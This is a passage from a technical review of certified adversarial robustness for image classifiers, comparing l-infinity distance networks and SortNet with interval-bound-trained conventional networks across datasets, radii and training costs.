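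As a small example, let an image have the features z = (0.6, 0.2), and let the top network score classes A and B as

A = ReLU(3z₁ − z₂)  and  B = ReLU(z₁ + 2z₂)

The scores are 1.6 for A and 1.0 for B. For ε = 0.08, A's interval has half-width (3 + 1)·0.08 = 0.32 and B's has half-width (1 + 2)·0.08 = 0.24. A's score is therefore at least 1.28 and B's is at most 1.24, which certifies class A.

For ε = 0.1, IBP gives a lower bound of 1.2 for A and an upper bound of 1.3 for B, so it cannot certify the prediction. The prediction is still safe. Both units are active throughout the cube, so A − B equals 2z₁ − 3z₂, which is at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. IBP cannot show this because it uses a low z₁ to bound A and a high z₁ to bound B. The true limit is ε = 0.12. Treating the whole network as 1-Lipschitz would wrongly certify a radius of 0.3, half the margin of 0.6.

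Zhang and colleagues reduce the looseness by combining the last affine layer with the subtraction of scores before they compute the bounds. If two class scores depend on the same hidden unit, its contributions can then cancel. The bounds can still be loose because the cube can contain combinations of feature values that no perturbed image produces. For instance, two features that copy the same pixel always move together, but the cube used in IBP includes points where they move in opposite directions.

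The backbone and the top network train together on

κ · CE(scores) + (1 − κ) · CE(worst-case score differences)

where CE is the cross-entropy and the differences in the second term come from IBP. On CIFAR-10, κ is 0, so only the worst-case term counts. The schedule for p is the same as in a pure distance network. While p stays at 8, the training value of ε rises from 0 to 8.8/255, slightly above the test value. The backbone uses ℓp weight decay and the top network ordinary weight decay.

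For SortNet backbones, Zhang and colleagues instead combine cross-entropy with the IBP-based hinge term, and lower the cross-entropy weight from 1 to 0.01 during training.

### When the top network helps

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the top network raised certified accuracy from 33.30% to 35.42% under the 2021 recipe. It also changed how the result depended on each part of that recipe.

| Training | Pure network, certified | Hybrid, certified | Hybrid, clean |
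|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation, identity start or weight decay | 7.02% | 27.76% | 37.68% |
| ℓp relaxation | 32.56% | 29.71% | 37.61% |
| ℓp relaxation, identity start | 32.71% | 35.02% | 48.97% |
| ℓp relaxation, identity start, ℓ2 weight decay | 29.01% | 32.49% | 45.34% |
| ℓp relaxation, identity start, ℓp weight decay | 33.30% | 35.42% | 50.80% |

Without the relaxation, the hybrid certifies four times as many images as the pure network. Gradients barely train the backbone in this case, so most of the learning probably happens in the top network, on nearly random features. With the relaxation alone, adding the top network lowers certified accuracy by almost three points. Adding the identity start on top of the relaxation gains 5.3 points for the hybrid but only 0.15 for the pure network, possibly because layers that begin by copying their inputs pass more of the image's information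 to the top network.

The final gain of 2.1 points in certified accuracy comes with a loss of 6.0 points in clean accuracy, from 56.80% to 50.80%. Accuracy under 100 PGD steps hardly changes, at 36.19% for the pure network and 36.51% for the hybrid. Most of the gain therefore comes from certifying more of the images that already withstood attacks. The loss function may explain part of the gain, since the hybrid was trained directly on its worst-case bounds, while the pure network used the hinge loss, which later turned out to work poorly.

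The 2021 results at other settings were mixed. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing, certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 rose from 77.48% to 79.23%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, certified accuracy stayed at about 51%, but clean accuracy rose from 60.33% to 65.62%.

With SortNet, the hybrid's advantage at 8/255 disappears. The pure network reaches 40.39% certified accuracy (median 40.08% over eight runs), and the hybrid reaches 39.99% (median 39.51%). At 2/255, the hybrid's median is higher by a quarter of a percentage point, which is within the spread between runs.

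Zhang and colleagues relied on hybrids for datasets with many classes. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, a hybrid with distance layers certified 16.31% of images in 2021, compared with 11.04% for the pure distance network with the later loss. On 64 × 64 ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a SortNet hybrid with 2,048 hidden units in its top network reached 13.48% clean accuracy and 9.02% certified accuracy at 1/255. They give no results for SortNet without a top network on either dataset, so the top network's contribution there is unknown.

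### Is a global Lipschitz bound too strict?

These results only partly support the original argument for the hybrid. A global Lipschitz bound does not in itself limit what a classifier can certify, because scores equal to signed ℓ∞ distances satisfy it and still certify the full robust radius. However, such scores are hard to represent with a practical network and hard to find by training.

The CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 suggest that training is a larger obstacle than the Lipschitz constraint. Changing the loss of the pure distance network added 6.8 points, three times the gain from adding the top network, without loosening the constraint. The constraint may matter more in practice on TinyImageNet, but the networks compared there also differ in their losses, and even in a hybrid the constraint applies to every layer of the backbone.

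### Convolutional versions and later uses

Distance networks can use convolutions, as most image classifiers do, but the first attempt did not improve certified accuracy. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained a hybrid with five convolutional distance layers on 3 × 3 patches. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, it reached 49.17% clean and 34.30% certified accuracy. Its certified accuracy was 1.1 points below the fully connected hybrid's, and it needed 4.6 times as many operations.

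The largest SortNet hybrid is convolutional in name only, because its first layer applies the same neurons to four patches that each cover 88% of the image (60 × 60 pixels out of 64 × 64). It takes about four times the computation of the fully connected version. Median certified accuracy at 1/255 rose from 17.46% to 17.64% on TinyImageNet and from 8.93% to 9.41% on the smaller version of ImageNet.

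Zhang and colleagues left to future work better convolutional designs and SortNets that learn their weights or a separate ρ for each neuron. Learning ρ is awkward because ρ controls the random masks, and the masking trick does not work for arbitrary weights. Much of the later work on Lipschitz layers, including the newer designs that Brau and colleagues catalogue, has addressed the Euclidean norm instead.

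Some later studies apply the ℓ∞ designs to new problems. *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations*, a 2025 paper, uses the distance neurons from 2021 to certify classifiers for data whose perturbations are measured by a general distance, not necessarily changes to pixels.

*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2023) uses SortNet to choose actions in video games. The network scores each possible action, and a perturbation of the screen image smaller than half the margin between the top two scores is certified not to change the chosen action. Training SortNet directly by trial and error was difficult because the observations change as the player improves, which makes the means used for normalization unreliable. A conventional network therefore learns each game first, and SortNet is then trained to imitate its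 actions on 100,000 recorded observations. The loss combines cross-entropy with a margin term for correctly imitated actions.

On four Atari games, SortNet achieved certified action rates of 99.69% to 100% at ε = 1/255. The best competing method also reached 100% on Pong and did slightly better on Freeway, but did worse on RoadRunner and BankHeist. These rates are far higher than certified accuracies on photographs, partly because they count every action that provably stays the same, even a bad one. At 99.69%, about three actions in every thousand remain uncertified, and any of them might change the course of a game. For larger perturbations, Nie and colleagues report scores under attack instead of certificates. On RoadRunner, SortNet scored 40,905 points under a PGD attack at 5/255, compared with 43,697 without an attack and 31,545 for the best earlier method under the same attack.

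## Certified accuracies compared with other methods

In 2022, SortNet had the highest certified accuracy in nearly every standard ℓ∞ setting. By June 2026, conventional ReLU networks were ahead in four of the five standard settings, but SortNet still led by about 4.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

### Results up to 2022

The main competing methods at the time trained conventional networks on worst-case bounds. For interval bound propagation (IBP), the table below uses a 2021 version by Shi and colleagues, who chose the initial weights so that the intervals grow at a constant rate from layer to layer. CROWN-IBP combines the intervals with tighter linear bounds, and the table shows the better of its two published versions. COLT combines adversarial training with provable bounds and certifies the finished network by mixed-integer linear programming, which is more precise than intervals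 but very slow.

Most of the figures come from the comparison in Zhang and colleagues' SortNet paper. Those for CIFAR-10 at 16/255 come from their 2022 paper on distance networks. PGD ran for 100 steps, or 20 for the 2021 distance networks on MNIST at 0.1, CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and TinyImageNet. A dash means no PGD result is available.

| Dataset and ε | Method | Clean | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
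| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP, 2021 | 98.84% | – | 97.95% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 98.83% | 98.19% | 97.76% |
| | COLT | 99.2% | – | 97.1% |
| | ℓ∞-distance, 2021 | 98.66% | 97.79% | 97.70% |
| | ℓ∞-distance, 2022 | 98.93% | 98.03% | 97.95% |
| | SortNet | 99.01% | 98.21% | 98.14% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP, 2021 | 97.67% | – | 93.10% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 98.18% | 93.95% | 92.98% |
| | COLT | 97.3% | – | 85.7% |
| | ℓ∞-distance, 2021 | 98.54% | 94.62% | 92.64% |
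| | ℓ∞-distance hybrid, 2021 | 98.56% | 95.05% | 93.09% |
| | ℓ∞-distance, 2022 | 98.56% | 94.73% | 93.20% |
| | SortNet | 98.46% | 94.64% | 93.40% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP, 2021 | 66.84% | – | 52.85% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.52% | 59.72% | 53.97% |
| | COLT | 78.4% | – | 60.5% |
| | ℓ∞-distance, 2021 | 60.33% | 51.55% | 50.94% |
| | ℓ∞-distance hybrid, 2021 | 65.62% | 51.47% | 51.05% |
| | ℓ∞-distance, 2022 | 60.61% | 54.28% | 54.12% |
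| | SortNet | 65.96% | 57.03% | 56.67% |
| | SortNet hybrid | 67.72% | 57.83% | 56.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP, 2021 | 48.94% | – | 34.97% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 46.29% | 35.69% | 33.38% |
| | COLT | 51.7% | – | 27.5% |
| | ℓ∞-distance, 2021 | 56.80% | 36.19% | 33.30% |
| | ℓ∞-distance hybrid, 2021 | 50.80% | 36.51% | 35.42% |
| | ℓ∞-distance, 2022 | 54.30% | 41.84% | 40.06% |
| | SortNet | 54.84% | 41.50% | 40.39% |
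| | SortNet hybrid | 54.13% | 41.58% | 39.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | IBP, 2021 | 36.65% | – | 24.48% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 33.94% | 24.77% | 23.20% |
| | ℓ∞-distance, 2021 | 55.05% | 26.02% | 19.28% |
| | ℓ∞-distance, 2022 | 48.50% | 32.73% | 29.04% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP, 2021 | 25.71% | – | 17.64% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 27.82% | 20.52% | 15.86% |
| | ℓ∞-distance hybrid, 2021 | 21.82% | 18.09% | 16.31% |
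| | ℓ∞-distance, 2022 | 12.57% | 11.09% | 11.04% |
| | SortNet hybrid, larger version | 25.69% | 21.57% | 18.18% |
| ImageNet 64 × 64, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 16.23% | 10.26% | 8.73% |
| | SortNet hybrid, larger version | 14.79% | 11.93% | 9.54% |

SortNet or its hybrid had the highest certified accuracy in every setting where Zhang and colleagues tested it except CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where COLT's was 3.6 points higher. They still describe SortNet as the best method that can be certified in a reasonable time, because certifying COLT's network took about 100,000 seconds (more than a day). At 8/255, COLT's certified accuracy fell to 27.5%, and randomized smoothing's fell similarly, from 62.6% to about 25%.

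The networks in this table differ greatly in size. According to Zhang and colleagues, COLT's network for 8/255 uses 6.9 million operations per image and their distance network uses 121 million, so size may explain part of COLT's lower certified accuracy. GroupSort's poor MNIST result also came from a smaller network, with 2.9 million operations against the distance network's 82.7 million. On TinyImageNet, however, CROWN-IBP used 5.22 billion operations, 33 times as many as the 2021 hybrid, but certified slightly fewer images.

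The SortNet rows give results for single networks, while the rows for the 2022 distance networks give medians of eight runs, so SortNet's small lead over them at 8/255 is weak evidence that it performs better.

### Conventional networks from 2024 to 2026

The methods that overtook SortNet train on two estimates of the worst-case loss at once, a lower bound from an attack such as PGD and an upper bound from IBP. Training on the lower bound alone produces accurate networks that verifiers cannot certify, while training on the upper bound alone produces networks that are easy to certify but inaccurate. De Palma and colleagues gave the name "expressive losses" to a family of losses that can move between the two bounds. One of the simplest, MTL-IBP, is a weighted average:

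(1 − α) · loss under attack + α · IBP loss

AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues published in June 2026, changes the first term. It trains a student network on attacked images to reproduce the class probabilities that a teacher gives for the clean images. The teacher has the same architecture and has already been adversarially trained. If the teacher assigns 60% to "dog" and 20% to "cat", the student's score for "dog" should ideally exceed its score for "cat" by log 3, or about 1.1, whereas training on the label "dog" alone would always favor a larger difference. Replacing the adversarially trained teacher with a conventionally trained one had a modest effect on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, lowering certified accuracy from 35.85% to 35.37%. CC-DIST, a related method by De Palma, trains the student to match the teacher's internal features instead of its output probabilities.

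After training, Melis and colleagues certify each image with increasingly precise verifiers, starting with IBP and ending with branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases until it can settle each one. They allow up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives clean and certified accuracy in percent. SortNet's entries for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and for TinyImageNet are hybrids.

| Dataset and ε | SortNet | IBP, retuned | MTL-IBP | CC-DIST | AD-CERT |
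|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.01 / 98.14 | 98.87 / 98.26 | 99.18 / 98.37 | – | 99.25 / 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.46 / 93.40 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.74 / 93.90 | – | 98.85 / 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72 / 56.94 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 81.55 / 64.60 | 79.21 / 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69 / 18.18 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 43.78 / 27.88 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

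Conventional networks now lead by 8.1 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, by 10.0 on TinyImageNet and by about half a point on MNIST. SortNet is ahead of AD-CERT at 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' table. They acknowledge this in the paper, but write in their conclusion that AD-CERT outperforms all prior methods across five benchmarks.

The figures for IBP and MTL-IBP come from CTBENCH, where Mao and colleagues gave every method a comparable training schedule, the same kind of verification and carefully tuned settings. Nearly all the methods did better than in their original papers, and the newer ones lost much of their claimed advantage over older ones. IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 rose from 44.79% in 2018 to 52.85% in 2021 and 55.99% in CTBENCH. This reduces SortNet's lead over IBP at that radius from 12 points to one, and on MNIST and TinyImageNet the retuned IBP is ahead of SortNet.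 On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP gained only 0.3 points after 2021.

Melis and colleagues took SortNet's figures from the 2022 paper, so SortNet was not similarly retuned. A new implementation can change results considerably. CC-DIST certified 64.60% at 2/255 in De Palma's paper but 59.80% when Melis and colleagues trained it with AD-CERT's settings, though they concede that more tuning might narrow the difference. This 4.80-point difference is ten times AD-CERT's 0.48-point lead over the published CC-DIST figure.

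The conventional methods' results also vary by chance. Over three runs at 8/255, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% certified accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and MTL-IBP averaged 35.05% with a standard deviation of 0.90. SortNet's lead at this radius is too large for such variation to explain, even if we compare its median with AD-CERT's average.

### The record at 8/255 and generated training images

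Among methods that use no extra data, SortNet still has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 (40.39%) in the June 2026 comparison. That comparison concentrates on ReLU networks and includes no other Lipschitz design, so it is weaker evidence of how SortNet compares with recent Lipschitz networks than with conventional ones.

The highest certified accuracy with generated training images is 41.78%. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, trained distance networks and SortNets on a mixture of 30% real and 70% generated images. The diffusion model that generated the images was trained only on CIFAR-10's training set, so the networks gained no information from other photographs. The group extended the study in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (2024). The table lists the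 best result for each network and training length at 8/255, as clean and certified accuracy in percent.

| Network | Epochs | Real images only | With generated images | Generated images used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-distance | 800 | 57.34 / 34.25 | 61.04 / 36.98 | 1 million |
| ℓ∞-distance | 1,600 | 57.19 / 34.00 | 62.02 / 37.53 | 1 million |
| SortNet | 3,000 | 53.38 / 39.72 | 53.29 / 41.32 | 10 million |
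| SortNet | 6,000 | 53.36 / 39.05 | 52.41 / 40.70 | 1 million |
| SortNet without masks | 3,000 | 56.09 / 37.44 | 54.36 / 41.71 | 5 million |
| SortNet without masks | 6,000 | 54.81 / 36.50 | 54.75 / 41.78 | 10 million |

SortNet's gain from training with generated images depends on the baseline. Altstidl and colleagues report a gain of 1.39 points over the published 40.39%. The gain is 1.60 points over their own SortNet with masks and 3,000 epochs. The 5.28-point gain in the last row is larger mainly because its baseline is poor.

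Removing the random masks lowers certified accuracy by 2.3 points when training uses only real images, but raises it slightly when generated images are added. This suggests that the masks improved SortNet at 8/255 mostly by limiting overfitting, which the extra images can do instead. SortNet without masks (ρ = 0) is an ℓ∞-distance network, so the record appears to belong to a distance network trained with SortNet's recipe.

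The two rows labeled ℓ∞-distance don't show how well the best distance networks perform. Their baseline of 34.25% is close to the 33.30% of the 2021 recipe and far below the 40.06% that Zhang and colleagues reached with their 2022 loss. With generated images the figure is 37.53%, still below the 2022 result on real images alone.

More generated images hardly helped. In the detailed results from 2023, SortNet without masks certified between 41.41% and 41.78% in all six runs with 1, 5 or 10 million generated images, with no clear trend. The record therefore doesn't depend on a single lucky run, and the differences between dataset sizes are probably noise. Altstidl and colleagues found that the benefit correlates with how much the extra images narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, so further images help little once that gap has closed.

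On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, generated images raised the certified accuracy of SortNet without masks from 9.20% to 17.28%. There is no baseline with masks for this dataset, so part of the gain may again come from the images compensating for the missing masks. The distance network improved only from 9.36% to 10.47%.

In a first experiment with one of De Palma and colleagues' methods for conventional networks, generated images made the results much worse. Altstidl and colleagues did not investigate further, so it is not known whether a different training schedule could make the images useful for that method too.

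### How much the certificates lose

Comparing certified accuracy with accuracy under attack separates weak certificates from weak networks. For the 2022 distance network at 8/255, the CIFAR-10 test images divide as follows:

- 45.7% are misclassified without any perturbation.
- 12.5% are classified correctly until PGD changes the prediction.
- 1.8% withstand PGD but have no certificate.
- 40.1% have a certificate.

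A perfect verifier could therefore add at most 1.8 points. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the trained network, which misclassifies many clean images and is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations of others.

PGD may be a weak attack on these networks. Each class score depends locally on a single pixel value, so a step along the exact gradient changes at most ten of the 3,072 values. But a stronger attack could only lower the 41.84% accuracy under PGD, which would leave even less room for a better verifier to raise the certified accuracy.

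The next table gives each network's certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, between which its true robust accuracy must lie. To measure accuracy under attack, Melis and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, and Zhang and colleagues used PGD.

| Dataset and ε | ℓ∞-distance, 2022 | SortNet | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95–98.03% | 98.14–98.21% | 98.53–98.55% |
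| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.20–94.73% | 93.40–94.64% | 93.98–94.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 54.12–54.28% | 56.94–57.83% | 65.08–68.39% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.06–41.84% | 40.39–41.50% | 35.84–36.69% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 11.04–11.09% | 18.18–21.57% | 28.19–31.14% |

In most cases, these ranges show whether the SortNet or AD-CERT network is more robust, regardless of the verifier used. At 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy exceeds AD-CERT's accuracy under attack, so even a perfect verifier could not put this AD-CERT network ahead. At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, AD-CERT's certified accuracy exceeds SortNet's accuracy under attack. The ranges overlap only on MNIST at 0.3, so they don't show which network is more robust there.

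Methods other than distance networks can also produce narrow ranges. AD-CERT's range at 8/255 is 0.85 points wide, compared with 1.11 for SortNet, but narrowing it took hours of verification.

Networks without certificates do far better under attack. Brau and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 74% for the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which learned from 300 million generated images. That figure is only an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy, but it is more than 30 points above 41.78%.

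Much of that difference probably comes from scale. The teacher that Melis and colleagues used at 8/255 is a seven-layer convolutional network with 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack. SortNet's certified accuracy is almost as high as this ordinary adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack, although SortNet's clean accuracy is nearly 19 points lower. Adversarial training improves greatly with larger networks and more data, while certified networks have improved less. Altstidl and colleagues found that the benefit of generated images levels off at about a million images regardless of network size, which they contrast with earlier results for adversarial training. However, they varied the size only of ℓ2 networks, because enlarging the fully connected ℓ∞ networks was too computationally demanding.

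### Training and certification times

Distance networks are quick to train per epoch but need many epochs. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, Zhang and colleagues measured 14.0 seconds per CIFAR-10 epoch for SortNet, 70.4 for the 2021 version of IBP and 252 for COLT. For the distance networks, the total CIFAR-10 times in the table are estimates, calculated by multiplying the time per epoch by the number of epochs. AD-CERT's times are totals measured on part of an A100, a data-center card, and do not appear to include training the teacher.

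| Network | Hardware | Epochs | Training | Certifying the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-distance, 2022, 8/255 | RTX 3090 | 1,300 | 6.8 hours | 1.7 seconds |
| SortNet, 8/255 | RTX 3090 | 3,000 | 11.7 hours | 8.0 seconds |
| AD-CERT, 8/255 | part of an A100 | 240 | 4.4 hours | 9.9 hours |
| AD-CERT, 2/255 | part of an A100 | 160 | 7.4 hours | 3.0 days |

Training times are of the same order, though the hardware differs too much for an exact comparison. Certification times differ by a factor of thousands, which matters if a system has to certify each new image as it arrives, but much less for a one-time evaluation of a network. Conventional networks can also be certified quickly. Certifying the 2021 version of IBP with intervals alone took 4.0 seconds, though its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 12 points below AD-CERT's.

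On 64 × 64 ImageNet, an epoch took 16,269 seconds for CROWN-IBP, 715 for the smaller SortNet hybrid, and 2,192 for the larger one. Training the larger hybrid took four days on two graphics cards.

### Why the lead depends on ε

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues observed that distance networks do best at relatively large ε. They argued that the Lipschitz property is most useful at these radii. At a very small radius such as 2/255, it offers little advantage, and distance networks are still harder to optimize and generalize less well than conventional ones.

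The newer CIFAR-10 results fit this account. SortNet is 8.1 points behind AD-CERT at 2/255 and 4.5 points ahead at 8/255. The MNIST results do not fit a rule based on ε alone. AD-CERT leads SortNet by 0.58 points at 0.3, a radius nearly ten times 8/255, which is slightly more than its 0.39-point lead at 0.1.

SortNet has lower certified accuracy than AD-CERT at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet because it classifies fewer images correctly. At 2/255, SortNet certifies 84% of the images it classifies correctly and AD-CERT 82%. On TinyImageNet, both certify about 70–71%. SortNet's clean accuracy on TinyImageNet, 25.69%, is lower than AD-CERT's certified accuracy, so SortNet would still trail if it certified every correct answer. At 8/255, the two networks have similar clean accuracy, but SortNet certifies 74% of its correct answers and AD-CERT 67%.

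Conventional networks also lose clean accuracy faster as ε grows. As ε rose from 2/255 to 8/255 and then 16/255, the clean accuracy of the 2021 version of IBP fell from 66.84% to 48.94% and then 36.65%, while that of the 2022 distance network fell from 60.61% to 54.30% and then 48.50%. Much of a distance network's accuracy loss seems to come from the restrictions on its neurons, which apply at any ε, whereas a conventional network's loss grows with ε.

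The likely reason is the weight α that AD-CERT puts on the IBP loss. It is 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.005 for TinyImageNet, so training can concentrate on accuracy under attack and leave much of the certification to the verifier. At 8/255, α is 0.5. Melis and colleagues varied α on TinyImageNet and found that lowering it raises clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, but that certified accuracy collapses once α falls below some threshold. At 8/255 that threshold is evidently much higher, and the network has to give up more accuracy to remain certifiable. The student's clean accuracy is 9.5 points below its teacher's at 2/255 and 19.9 points below at 8/255.

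On MNIST, the larger radius (ε = 0.3) also requires a weight of 0.5, but the student loses only 0.6 points of clean accuracy. Because this loss is small, conventional networks remain slightly ahead even at that radius.

It is less clear why distance networks classify so few images correctly at small radii. Poor generalization is part of the reason on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, SortNet's clean accuracy is 5.4 points higher than the 2022 distance network's, possibly because of its random masks. Another difference is that SortNet is fully connected on CIFAR-10, while AD-CERT uses convolutions, which suit images better. Altstidl and colleagues tested generated images only at 8/255, where distance networks were already strongest, so their results do not show whether more data would help at 2/255.
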